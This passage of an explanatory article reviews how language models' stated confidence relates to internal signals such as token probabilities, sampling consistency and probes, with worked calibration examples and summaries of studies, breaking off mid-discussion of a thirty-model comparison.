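# Agreement between internal probabilities and stated confidence in language models

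## What it means for a language model to be confident and to say so

A large language model is a computer program that continues text, and most people use one as a chatbot that answers questions. Some of the answers are wrong, so it helps to know how likely each one is to be right. One indication is the model's stated confidence, given in words such as "I am 90% sure" or "probably". Another is its internal confidence, which researchers can estimate from numbers computed in producing the answer. The two often disagree, and most users see only the stated confidence.

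In this field, "sure" and "confident" are shorthand for a measurement. Calling a model 64% sure of an answer implies nothing about whether the model has feelings or awareness.

### From a question to an answer

In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) asked GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI, "What is 952 − 55?" Software first splits the question into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. A model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, typically 50,000 to 200,000 according to *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for non-specialists.

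The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, from a dozen to more than a hundred. Each layer updates a token's list with information from the tokens before it. In Barolo's example, the word "bank" enters with the same numbers whether the sentence is about a river or a deposit, but comes out with very different ones. These lists are called hidden states because they are not part of the output, but anyone who has the model's files can read them and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from them whether the answer will be right.

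The model uses its last hidden state to compute a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score, then dividing each result by the sum of them all. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) give an example with a vocabulary of four tokens, whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Suppose the tokens were the candidate answers 897, 907, 887 and 1007. The exponentials are 12.182, 3.857, 2.718 and 0.368, which add up to 19.125. The probability of 897, the right answer, is 12.182 / 19.125, or about 0.64. The other three get 0.20, 0.14 and 0.02.

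The program still has to pick one token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, so it would print 897 every time. Sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, so it would print 897 in about 64 runs out of 100 and 907 in about 20. The program then adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one.

A setting called temperature divides the scores before softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the same scores give 897 a probability of 0.87, and at 2.0 they give it 0.45. The model is the same in both cases, so a figure for internal confidence means little unless the reader knows how it was computed.

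Longer answers bring a second difficulty. The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, and Lin and colleagues point out that this measures doubt about wording as well as about the claim. If a model could phrase the same claim in fifty ways, each phrasing may be improbable even when the claim is not in doubt. This is one reason researchers use several competing internal measures, none of which is a gold standard.

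### What instruction tuning adds

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual order of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token over an enormous body of text. This produces a base model, which continues a document and has no particular tendency to answer questions. Developers then train it further on examples of instructions with good responses. The last stage is preference tuning, which often uses reinforcement learning from human feedback: people compare answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. The result is an instruction-tuned model, the kind used in chatbots.

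An instruction-tuned model will usually answer when someone asks how sure it is. After this tuning, its token probabilities reflect both which text tends to follow which and what raters rewarded.

### Two ways of saying it

In an example from Lin and colleagues, GPT-3 answers 897 when asked for 952 − 55 and adds a confidence of 61%, or "Medium" in another version. A chatbot might instead use a hedge, a word or phrase that weakens a claim, as in "I think it's 897" or "It's probably 897". Hedges are closer to how people talk, but they are harder than numbers to compare with a probability because someone has to decide how much confidence each one conveys. The confidence a reader takes from the wording is a separate quantity, called perceived confidence. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked native speakers of seven languages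 for the lowest and highest confidence that a hedged answer conveyed. For English, the two bounds were 0.23 apart on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

A statement of confidence, whatever its form, is more generated text. The model produces "61%" the same way it produced the answer "897", one token at a time, and no step copies the probability of "897" into the statement. The hidden states behind the answer can influence the statement, but researchers have to find out by experiment whether they do and how strongly.

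### Three quantities and three relations

It helps to keep three things apart: internal confidence, stated confidence, and whether the answer is right. Each pair gives a different question.

- **Internal and stated confidence.** Does the model say what its internal signal indicates? This is faithfulness, and it has nothing to do with whether the answer is right.
- **Stated confidence and correctness.** Of the answers to which the model attaches "90%", are 90% right? This is the calibration of what it says.
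- **Internal confidence and correctness.** Of the answers with an internal confidence of 90%, are 90% right? This is the calibration of the internal signal.

The literature uses the word "calibration" inconsistently. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) uses "faithful calibration" for the match between stated and internal confidence. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, reserve "calibration" for comparisons of confidence with correctness, which is less confusing.

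A model's stated confidence can match its accuracy or its internal confidence without matching both. Consider two hypothetical models. The first has an internal confidence of 60% on a batch of questions, gives a stated confidence of 90% on each, and gets 90% of them right. Its stated confidence is perfectly calibrated but 30 points higher than its internal confidence. The second has an internal and stated confidence of 90% but gets only 60% of the questions right, so its stated confidence will mislead anyone who relies on it, even though it matches the internal signal exactly.

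Someone who only wants to know whether to act on an answer should prefer the first model. Someone who wants to use its statements as a window on its internal state should prefer the second. (Whether the first model's mismatch amounts to dishonesty is a harder matter, and depends on what one takes honesty to require.)

Faithfulness and calibration also differ in practice, because faithfulness can hold or fail on a single answer. An internal probability of 0.64 is close to a stated confidence of 61%, and we can see that without knowing what 952 − 55 is. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) stresses that calibration is a property of a population of answers. We can't judge it from one right answer given at 61%.

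### Measuring calibration

A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level *p*, a fraction *p* of its answers at that level are correct. Two measures are common in the research, and both can be computed from just eight invented answers.

| Answer | Internal confidence | Stated confidence | Right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.90 | yes |
| B | 0.75 | 0.90 | yes |
| C | 0.75 | 0.90 | yes |
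| D | 0.75 | 0.90 | no |
| E | 0.25 | 0.60 | yes |
| F | 0.25 | 0.60 | no |
| G | 0.25 | 0.60 | no |
| H | 0.25 | 0.60 | no |

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins by confidence. In each bin it takes the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers, and then it averages the gaps, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |share right in bin − average confidence in bin|

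Stated confidence falls into two bins in this example. At 0.90, three of four answers are right, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.15. At 0.60, one of four is right, so the gap is 0.35. Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is the average of the two gaps, 0.25. For internal confidence, both gaps are zero, so the ECE is also zero.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Four right and four wrong answers make 16 pairs. The right answer has the higher stated confidence in nine pairs, the two are tied in six, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in one (E against D). The AUROC is therefore (9 + 3) / 16 = 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

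Internal confidence also has an AUROC of 0.75 because it ranks the answers in the same order. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so a model can overstate its confidence in every answer without changing its AUROC, as long as the ranking stays the same. ECE does not measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If the model had stated 50% confidence in all eight answers, its ECE would be zero, since half are right, but its AUROC would be 0.5, no better than chance. ECE also depends on the choice of bins.

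*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, a 2026 paper on models that forecast events, reports a real case that resembles the invented table. It compares a probe on a model's hidden states with the probability the model states at the end of its reasoning. Over 3,020 forecasts, the two have almost the same AUROC (0.756 and 0.758), but the probe is better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.044 against 0.093 for the stated probability. Forecasts stated at 0.93 were right 70% of the time, and those stated at 0.75 were right 44% of the time. The comparison somewhat favours the probe, which was trained to predict correctness. Still, the hidden states contained the information needed for a better-calibrated probability than the one the model stated.

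Studies using the same measures find fairly consistently that instruction tuning worsens the calibration of internal signals, but they disagree about its effect on stated confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense summarise earlier work as showing that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that tuning harms their calibration. Terranova and colleagues tested 23 model variants and found that tuning generally worsened the calibration of internal signals but improved their AUROC. They also found that tuning improved the calibration of stated confidence. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite across 30 models, with a mean ECE of 0.287 for tuned models and 0.191 for base models.

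Differences in set-up may explain part of the conflict. Terranova and colleagues credit the improvement to tuned models' skill at following instructions and producing the required format. Zhang and colleagues gave their base models two worked examples of the format, which would make up for some of the base models' weakness in this skill. The models and tasks also differed, so this explanation is a guess.

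### Where the question came from

In 2020, the writer Gwern Branwen showed that GPT-3 could attach confidence statements to trivia answers if the prompt contained examples. Lin and colleagues tested this ability in a formal experiment in 2022 and were, to their knowledge, the first to show a model expressing calibrated uncertainty about its own answers in natural language.

"Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words" (Lin et al., 2022) used 21 kinds of arithmetic task and recorded how often GPT-3 got each sub-type right. GPT-3 was then trained on about 10,000 examples, each consisting of a question, its own answer and a confidence label equal to its success rate on that sub-type. If it solved 61% of a certain sort of subtraction, every such answer was labelled 61%, whether right or wrong. In a second version, five words replaced the numbers. Arbitrary names ("john", "sam") worked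 very slightly better than "lowest" to "highest", so the model could evidently learn a confidence scale from labels that had no prior connection to confidence.

The model was trained only on addition and subtraction, then tested on other problems to see whether its calibration carried over. On questions with several correct answers, such as naming a prime below some number, the average calibration gap (computed much like ECE) was 16.4 percentage points for stated numbers and 33.7 for the probability of the answer's own tokens. On multiplication and division, token probabilities did better, with a gap of 9.4 points against 19.0 for stated numbers, but a constant guess did better than both, at 8.5. The paper's description of the model as "moderately calibrated" under a change of task seems about right.

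This experiment trained GPT-3's stated confidence to match the correctness of its answers, rather than to report an internal signal. Lin and colleagues noted that a model could become calibrated by imitating a calibrated speaker, without sharing the speaker's beliefs. They thought this unlikely for GPT-3, partly because 50 examples in the prompt worked nearly as well as the full training, which suggests that the model already had usable features. They also found that a simple formula based on the number of digits and the type of operation did worse than GPT-3's statements. On the multiple-answer questions, however, the formula's squared error was only slightly higher (29.7 against 29.0), which weakens this second reason.

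*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) recounts how later researchers tried plain prompting, reinforcement learning and distillation from better-calibrated models. Most of that work aimed to make a model's stated confidence match the correctness of its answers. A method can achieve this without making stated confidence match anything inside the model.

### When the text is all there is

A developer with full access to a model can read its probabilities instead of relying on its stated confidence, but most people cannot. Zhang and colleagues observe that internal signals are unavailable in many deployed systems, and *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes stated confidence as the main natural-language channel through which ordinary users learn about uncertainty. Software that acts on a model's output often lacks access to internal signals too. If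 a model's internal signal indicates that a court citation is doubtful but the sentence presents it as settled, the lawyer reading it gets no warning.

Users also can't easily look up how far to trust such statements. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They found that none reported calibration, though each gave results on dozens of tests.

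## Which internal signal counts as the model's confidence

Because researchers use several internal measures, a stated confidence of 90% may match one of them and miss another by a wide margin. The differences are easiest to see on a single answer. Suppose someone asks a chatbot who the third president of the United States was, and it answers "Thomas Jefferson". (The figures for this example are invented.)

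### Several measures of one answer

The most direct measure is token probability. If the model gives "Thomas" a probability of 0.60 and then gives "Jefferson" 0.95, the raw probability of the answer is the product, 0.57. Products shrink as answers get longer, so ten tokens at 0.95 each would score only 0.60. Many researchers therefore use a length-normalised probability, the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is √0.57 or about 0.75 here. Using the first token's probability alone, 0.60 here, takes less computation.

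All of these scores depend on the wording as well as the claim, so any probability the model gives to plain "Jefferson" lowers the score of "Thomas Jefferson". Mahaut, Aina and colleagues (2024), in *Factual Confidence of LLMs*, call this a major limitation of sequence probabilities. The problem is worse for the first-token score, because if an answer opens with "It was", the score is the probability of "It", which has little to do with who was president. Length normalisation favours predictable wording. "Jefferson" is easy to predict after "Thomas", so it lifts the score from 0.60 to 0.75 while adding little evidence about who the third president was.

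Sampling consistency avoids the wording problem by comparing whole answers. Suppose the original answer is Jefferson, and ten runs at a temperature above zero produce "Thomas Jefferson" five times, "Jefferson" twice, "It was Jefferson" once, "John Adams" once and "James Monroe" once. Eight of the ten agree with the original answer, so its consistency is 0.80. The procedure varies between studies. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) uses three samples at a temperature of 0.7, while Mahaut and colleagues draw ten at 1.0 and average the agreement over all pairs. A lower temperature generally makes the same model look more consistent.

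Semantic entropy uses the same samples to measure how widely the answers spread over different meanings. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed it because one idea can take many wordings. Software puts two answers in the same cluster if each implies the other, usually relying on a second model to judge this. In the simple version that *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) uses, *p*(*c*) is the share of samples in cluster *c*, and

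H = −Σ *p*(*c*) log *p*(*c*)

The clusters here have shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, so H is 0.64. It would be zero if all ten answers meant the same and 2.30 if they all differed in meaning. Treating every wording as a separate answer would give 1.36, so clustering removes about half of the apparent uncertainty. The term "semantic entropy" is used for more than one formula. Zhang and colleagues estimate each cluster's probability from the token probabilities of its members, then take an unweighted average of the logarithms. With the same three shares, their formula gives 1.61.

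Another approach is to ask the model whether its answer is true and read the probability of its reply. The prompt shows the question and "Thomas Jefferson" as a proposed answer, then offers two options, (A) True and (B) False. If the model assigns a probability of 0.63 to A, 0.07 to B, and the rest to other text, P(True) is 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.07) = 0.90.

The last candidate is a probe on the hidden states. A simple probe multiplies each number in a hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total *z* to a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + *e*^−*z*). For example, a hidden state of 0.8, −0.5 and 1.2, with weights of 1.0, −0.4 and 0.5 and a constant of −0.6, gives a total of 1.0 and a probability of 0.73. Real hidden states have thousands of numbers. Researchers usually find the weights by training the probe on answers they have already marked right or wrong,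 so it can use anything in the hidden state that correlates with being right, including the topic and difficulty of the question.

Leaving aside entropy, which has a different scale, these measures put one answer from one model anywhere between 0.57 and 0.90.

### Where P(True) came from

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), from Anthropic, introduced P(True), mostly using base models of up to 52 billion parameters. The team had found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions if the prompt labelled the options with letters. A letter is a single token, so the model does not have to split its probability between wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". P(True) turns any question into this lettered format.

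P(True) worked less well on the models' own answers than on options written by people. It also depended on what the prompt contained. Without worked examples, it was poorly calibrated and typically close to 50%. Adding twenty examples helped, mainly by improving calibration rather than AUROC. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped, more on short answers than on code or maths word problems.

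The same paper tried to measure whether a model knows an answer before it gives one, a quantity called P(IK), for "I know". The team sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained the model, with an extra output added, to predict the share that were correct. These predictions had an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions. On a story-completion task, the AUROC was only 0.606, but it rose to 0.853 when training included that task and others. Because this training changed the whole model, the result shows what a model can learn to predict about itself, which may be more than its original hidden states contained.

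Kadavath and colleagues discuss two problems with their P(IK) measure. The first, suggested by Owain Evans, is that random guessing can look like knowledge. If a model is asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 and picks a number at random, it will be right about three times in four, and will appear to "know" the answer to that degree. The second is that P(IK) might measure how hard a question is for any model. They compared two models of similar ability trained on different data, and each was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's, which partly answers the second concern.

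*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* also reports a quick test on a model tuned with human feedback. The model's probabilities looked badly calibrated, but setting the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected them on three evaluations. Much of the apparent overconfidence therefore came from the scale of the model's logits, which temperature adjusts.

### The same answer after different text

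Token probability seems to need the fewest decisions of these measures, but some text must still come before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) measured how much that text matters. They tested five open instruction-tuned models on four question-answering datasets (TriviaQA, SciQ, TruthfulQA and part of MMLU), for 20 settings of 734 to 1,155 questions each.

Each model first received a prompt asking for its best guess and the probability that the guess was correct, which it wrote after "Guess:" and "Probability:". Kim and Kang then kept the answer, the stated probability and the correctness label the same, and varied only the text before the answer when they computed its length-normalised token probability. In the bare context, that text was the question followed by "Answer:", and in the producing context it was the full prompt that had led to the answer.

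Replacing the bare question with the prompt that produced the answer raised the average token score from 0.149 to 0.732. The token score's AUROC also rose, from 0.568 to 0.757, with an increase in all 20 settings, so the prompt changed how answers were ranked as well as the scale of the scores. The stated numbers were the same in both cases, with an AUROC of 0.702. A researcher using the bare question would therefore conclude that stated confidence separates right from wrong answers better than the token score does, while one using the original prompt would usually conclude the opposite.

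The average ECE of the token score was almost identical in the two contexts, at 0.309 and 0.308, but the scores erred in opposite directions. They were too low in 18 of the 20 settings after the bare question and too high in all 20 after the producing prompt. Switching context changed the gap in ECE between stated and token confidence by an average of 0.287 within individual settings, which is nearly as large as the gap itself, which averaged 0.304 in the bare context. The switch reversed which signal looked better calibrated in 8 of the 20 settings, and the statistical intervals supported all eight reversals.

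To find out which part of the text was responsible, Kim and Kang built up the prompt in steps and scored the same answers after each version, once with "Answer:" in front and once with "Guess:". These are the averages over the 20 settings:

| Prompt | AUROC after "Answer:" | AUROC after "Guess:" | Mean token score after "Guess:" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.549 | 0.611 | 0.229 |
| Request for a short guess only | 0.722 | 0.719 | 0.582 |
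| Confidence prompt without the request for a probability | 0.742 | 0.759 | 0.663 |
| Full confidence prompt | 0.709 | 0.757 | 0.732 |

Most of the improvement comes from asking for a short guess. Also asking for a probability raises the scores in the "Guess:" column but hardly affects the ranking. Each edit's share of the improvement depends on the order in which the edits are made. Asking for a short guess may help because a chatbot given a bare question tends to begin a full sentence, which makes a two-word answer improbable however well the model knows the fact.

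An answer's score after the prompt that produced it is also biased, since it is high partly because greedy decoding chose the answer's tokens for their high probability after that prompt. Kim and Kang checked this with a second set of answers, which the models gave when asked only for a short guess. The two sets had nearly the same average score after the bare question, but after the confidence prompt, the answers produced by that prompt scored 0.187 higher on average.

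The effect of context also appeared in four larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters. It was weaker in base models, and it was small for four of the five models in a multiple-choice format. The experiments cover short factual answers in English, which the models gave without reasoning first.

### Supplying the answer

Stated confidence was also sensitive to wording. Kim and Kang put an answer they chose after "Guess:" and had the model fill in only the probability. The prompt did not identify who had written the answer.

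TriviaQA lists several accepted forms of each answer. The models gave the standard form 0.114 more confidence than the first alternative, although both are correct. The standard form is also much closer to how the models answer. A correct answer got only 0.056 more confidence than a plausible wrong one taken from another model, and in 46% of pairs both got the same confidence. When Kim and Kang used the first alternative as the correct answer on TriviaQA, the wrong answer got slightly more confidence.

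On questions a model had got wrong, it gave its own wrong answer 0.044 more confidence than another model's wrong answer, and about as much as the correct answer. The model might be favouring its own work, but the answers weren't labelled by author, so a simpler explanation is that it still finds its original answer the most plausible. Answers taken from unrelated questions got only 0.183 on average, so the confidence scores were far more useful for detecting absurd answers than believable mistakes.

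### What a comparison needs to report

Kim and Kang turned these results into a checklist for anyone comparing stated confidence with token probability. A report should give:

- the prompt and decoding method that produced the answer
- confirmation that the token score and the right-or-wrong label both refer to the model's own answer
- the full text before the answer when the token score is computed, including the chat formatting, and where the answer begins
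- how the token probabilities are combined
- the rule for marking an answer right, and the answer format
- a ranking measure such as AUROC as well as ECE
- the method of estimating ECE and its bins
- intervals for the difference, with a winner named only where they exclude zero in both contexts
- the source and exact wording of any answer supplied to the model.

Requiring an exact match with the reference answer changed the ECE gap by 0.181 in the bare context but by only 0.005 in the producing one. Using the first token instead of the length-normalised score changed the gap by 0.054 to 0.060, and switching the ECE estimator changed it by at most 0.027.

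Published studies do not follow a common convention for measuring a model's internal confidence. Kim and Kang reviewed twelve studies that used fifteen methods to compare stated confidence with a probability-based measure. For eleven of the methods, it is clear which prompt the measure came from. Six of those prompts did not ask for confidence and five did. The sample was not designed to represent the field, but it shows that two studies of "token confidence" can have conflicting results while measuring different things.

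### Is one of them the real one?

The model's output comes directly from its token probabilities, and using them requires no second model to judge meanings and no training labels. These are good reasons to use token probability to predict which words the model will write. But the probability of writing the answer was 0.149 after one text and 0.732 after another. Both values are accurate, and nothing in the mathematics makes either one the model's confidence in the fact.

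Sampling consistency has a better claim, in the absence of any neutral prompt, because it gives confidence a meaning that people can check.

In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) propose that "I am confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again. Anyone can test this by asking again, without access to the model's files.

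A measure of confidence should be high when a model repeats a popular myth ten times out of ten, because the model is confident, though wrong. The usual objection to semantic entropy is that models can repeat the same mistake. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, where it separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.58, against 0.77 to 0.92 for probes. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to catch errors, but it is not a reason to reject semantic entropy as a measure of confidence.

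A stronger objection is that a model's answers can be stable for reasons unrelated to evidence. Kadavath and colleagues note that reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's predictions on whatever earned the most reward, and Zhang and colleagues find that the probabilities of instruction-tuned models often cluster near 1. Such a model may repeat an answer because of its tuning rather than because it is confident.

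Trained probes predict correctness best in some comparisons. Mahaut and colleagues, for example, found them the most reliable of five kinds of measure tested on eight open models. But a probe trained to predict correctness may not measure the model's confidence. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) points out that correctness is a relation between the output and the world, and the model may not represent that relation at all. In that paper's tests, hidden states improved the prediction of correctness by at most about 3 percentage points over simple features of the prompt.

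Other controls also shrink the probe's advantage. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, built a baseline from everything available without hidden states, including the prompt, the answer's text, token scores and repeated samples. Adding hidden states raised AUROC by about 0.004 on a recall task and 0.039 on multiple-choice questions. The first gain was small partly because the baseline was already close to perfect. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that hidden states early in the reasoning added little across questions once the baseline included difficulty. They could still separate right from wrong answers to the same question, which difficulty cannot explain.

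P(True) has the advantage of being about a particular claim rather than a string of words. Its weakness as an internal measure is that the model must still answer a question about its answer, as it does when stating its confidence, although researchers read the probability of the reply instead of the reply itself. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) gives evidence that stated confidence draws on an evaluation made after the answer, so P(True) may be more closely related to stated confidence than token probability is.

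The alternative is to treat each of these signals as an imperfect measure of something nobody observes directly. Social scientists have tests for this situation, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies them to AI benchmarks. These tests check whether measures of the same thing agree with each other, and whether they agree more than measures of different things do.

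*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared stated confidence, probes and sampling in five small Qwen2.5 models. Probes and sampling agreed moderately in most cases, but the researchers had trained the probes to predict disagreement among samples, so some agreement was guaranteed. The correlation between stated confidence and the probe was only 0.086. Recalibrating each signal separately for every combination of model and task raised it to 0.83, mostly because some combinations were harder than others. Two signals can therefore appear to measure the same confidence when both reflect how hard the task is for the model.

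Ghosh and colleagues also compared their probes with a classifier that used only the words of the question. On factual recall, the classifier did at least as well as the probe at the earliest layer where the probe worked in 9 of 11 cases. The probe at its best layer beat the classifier in all 11, but choosing the best of 21 layers biases the comparison in the probe's favor. The ranking of the signals also depended on the metric. On 842 questions, recalibrated stated confidence had the lowest ECE, followed by the probe and then sampling. The order was reversed for resolution, which measures how well a signal sorts answers into groups with different accuracy.

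There may still be something to measure. Some procedures are plainly worse than others, and the bare question looks like a bad way to score a chatbot's short answer. Sensible procedures also disagree less than arbitrary ones. When Kim and Kang started from a prompt that asked for a short guess, moving to the full confidence prompt shifted the ECE gap by 0.113, compared with 0.287 when they started from the bare question, and no reversal was statistically clear.

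The evidence favours the measurement view, and the right measure depends on its use. When a model is deciding whether to give its own answer, Kim and Kang recommend the token score from the prompt that produced the answer. Sampling consistency is a more direct measure of whether the model would stand by an answer. If the model reasons in text, researchers must also decide which part of the output to score. A claim that a model overstates its confidence is therefore much stronger if it holds for both token probability and sampling consistency, and if researchers report the procedure for each.

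## How closely stated numbers follow internal probabilities

A model's stated confidence can match its internal probability in two ways. The two scores may rise and fall together across answers (association), or they may be close on each answer (agreement in size). Neither guarantees the other, so a study that reports only one is easy to misread.

### Association and size

Researchers usually measure association with a correlation coefficient. For *n* answers with internal confidence *x* and stated confidence *y*, whose averages are x̄ and ȳ, Pearson's correlation is

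*r* = Σ(*x* − x̄)(*y* − ȳ) / √(Σ(*x* − x̄)² × Σ(*y* − ȳ)²)

It is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line, −1 if they lie on a falling one, and near 0 if there is no linear trend. Spearman's correlation uses only the order of the answers. If *d* is the difference between an answer's rank on one score and its rank on the other, then

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

This formula assumes no ties, but stated scores have many, so the usual remedy is to apply Pearson's formula to the ranks. The simplest measure of how much *x* and *y* differ is the mean gap, Σ|*x* − *y*| / *n*.

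Here are five invented answers:

| Answer | Internal confidence | Stated confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| D | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| E | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

Pearson's correlation is 0.95, and Spearman's is 0.90 because only B and C swap ranks. The mean gap between stated and internal scores is 0.46. The stated scores would therefore work nearly as well as the internal probabilities for deciding which answers to double-check, but they are far off as estimates of those probabilities. Stated scores can also be close to the internal ones without being associated with them. If the internal scores ran from 0.86 to 0.94 in steps of 0.02 and the model stated 0.90 every time, the mean gap would be only 0.024, but there would be no association.

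### The first correlation studies

Kumar, Morabito and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Under the Hood*, gave six models multiple-choice questions on common sense, riddles and science. They measured internal confidence as the probability of the chosen option's letter divided by the total probability of all the option letters. In a second prompt, they showed the model the question, the options and its answer, which they attributed to "a language model", and asked how certain the model was of that answer. The six possible replies ran from "very certain", scored as 1.0, to "very uncertain", scored as 0.

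| Model | Spearman correlation, lowest to highest of five datasets |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.35 to 0.47 |
| GPT-3, tuned on instructions and human feedback | 0.25 to 0.40 |
| GPT-3, tuned on instructions | 0.13 to 0.19 |
| GPT-3 | −0.04 to 0.01 |
| Zephyr-7B | −0.14 to 0.15 |
| Phi-2 | −0.05 to 0.07 |

The correlation rises with each stage of tuning in the GPT family. But a low correlation can mean that a model could not follow the second prompt, which asks for its level of certainty. Phi-2 sometimes picked several levels at once, and Zephyr sometimes repeated the other answer options. The earliest GPT-3 model may have had similar trouble, in which case some of the rise reflects a better ability to answer in the requested format.

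Kumar and colleagues credit part of their result to the design of the second prompt. But when they tested it on the GPT-3 model tuned on human feedback, the full design gave a higher correlation than asking for a plain number on three datasets and a lower one on two. The correlation averaged 0.31 across the five datasets with either prompt.

When asked "Where did you meet your best friend since Kindergarten?", GPT-4 chose "School" with an internal confidence of 0.99 but rated its certainty at only 0.20. Both scores seem reasonable, since "School" is obviously the best option on the list and nobody can know where a stranger met their friend. Low correlation may therefore come partly from the two scores measuring different things.

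*Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2024) tested two small open models and two versions of GPT-3.5 on factual questions without answer options. All four models answered Google search queries, and the GPT-3.5 models also answered questions about celebrities' parents and those parents' children. The models labelled each answer "certain" or "uncertain". The internal measure was the average log probability of the answer's tokens. Its Spearman correlation with the labels was between 0.13 and 0.38 across the eight combinations of model and dataset.

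A two-word scale limits how high the correlation can be. Llama 2 chose "uncertain" for 19% of the search queries. Even if those had been the 19% with the lowest internal confidence, the correlation would have been only about 0.68. It was actually 0.24, so the coarse scale explains some, but not most, of the weakness.

### Which is better calibrated?

Ni and colleagues also found that token probability predicted whether an answer was right better than the model's stated confidence did. This seems to conflict with an earlier paper, *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023), which found that stated numbers were usually better calibrated than internal probabilities in models tuned on human feedback.

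Tian and colleagues asked five such models for a guess and the probability that it was correct. Token probabilities were unavailable for most of the models, so the study used sampling consistency as the internal measure, calculated as the share of ten samples that gave the most common answer. GPT-4's stated probabilities were better calibrated than sampling on all three datasets, with an ECE of 0.024 compared with 0.078 on TriviaQA, 0.201 compared with 0.219 on SciQ, and 0.350 compared with 0.445 on TruthfulQA. Asking for four guesses, each with a probability, reduced the ECE of the stated probabilities to 0.056 on SciQ and 0.198 on TruthfulQA. Claude 1 was an exception, because when it gave one guess, its stated probabilities were slightly worse calibrated than sampling on SciQ and TruthfulQA.

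Ni and colleagues measured how well token scores and the models' own verdicts of "certain" or "uncertain" matched correctness. They turned each token score into the same kind of verdict with a cut-off, which they chose on a fifth of the questions to fit correctness as well as possible. On the rest, the token-score verdict agreed with correctness for 73% of Llama 2's answers, and the model's own verdict for 45%. However, Llama 2 got only 30% of the questions right, so marking every answer "uncertain" would have scored 70%. The token score beat that baseline by more for ChatGPT, scoring 67% against 58%, while the model's own verdict scored 53%. Without any cut-off, token probability still correlated better with correctness in six of the eight combinations.

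So the two papers compare different internal measures with different kinds of statement, and use different tests. Kim and Kang showed that the text before the scored answer can by itself reverse such a comparison. I don't think the two results contradict each other, and neither shows that stated confidence follows internal confidence closely. If anything, the finding of Tian and colleagues suggests that it doesn't, because stated numbers can only be better calibrated than internal ones if they differ from them. Two identical sets of scores for the same answers would have the same ECE.

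### Thirty models and ten tasks

Zhang and colleagues measured association, size and calibration in 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Eight of the ten tasks had fixed answer options, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether two questions mean the same thing. Each model gave an answer and a confidence from 0 to 10. The team rescaled the probabilities of all the options to add up to 1, then compared the chosen option's probability with the stated confidence divided by 10.

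On individual answers, the correlation between stated and internal confidence averaged 0.135. Across settings, each consisting of one model on one task with one prompt, the correlation between average stated confidence and average internal confidence was 0.483.

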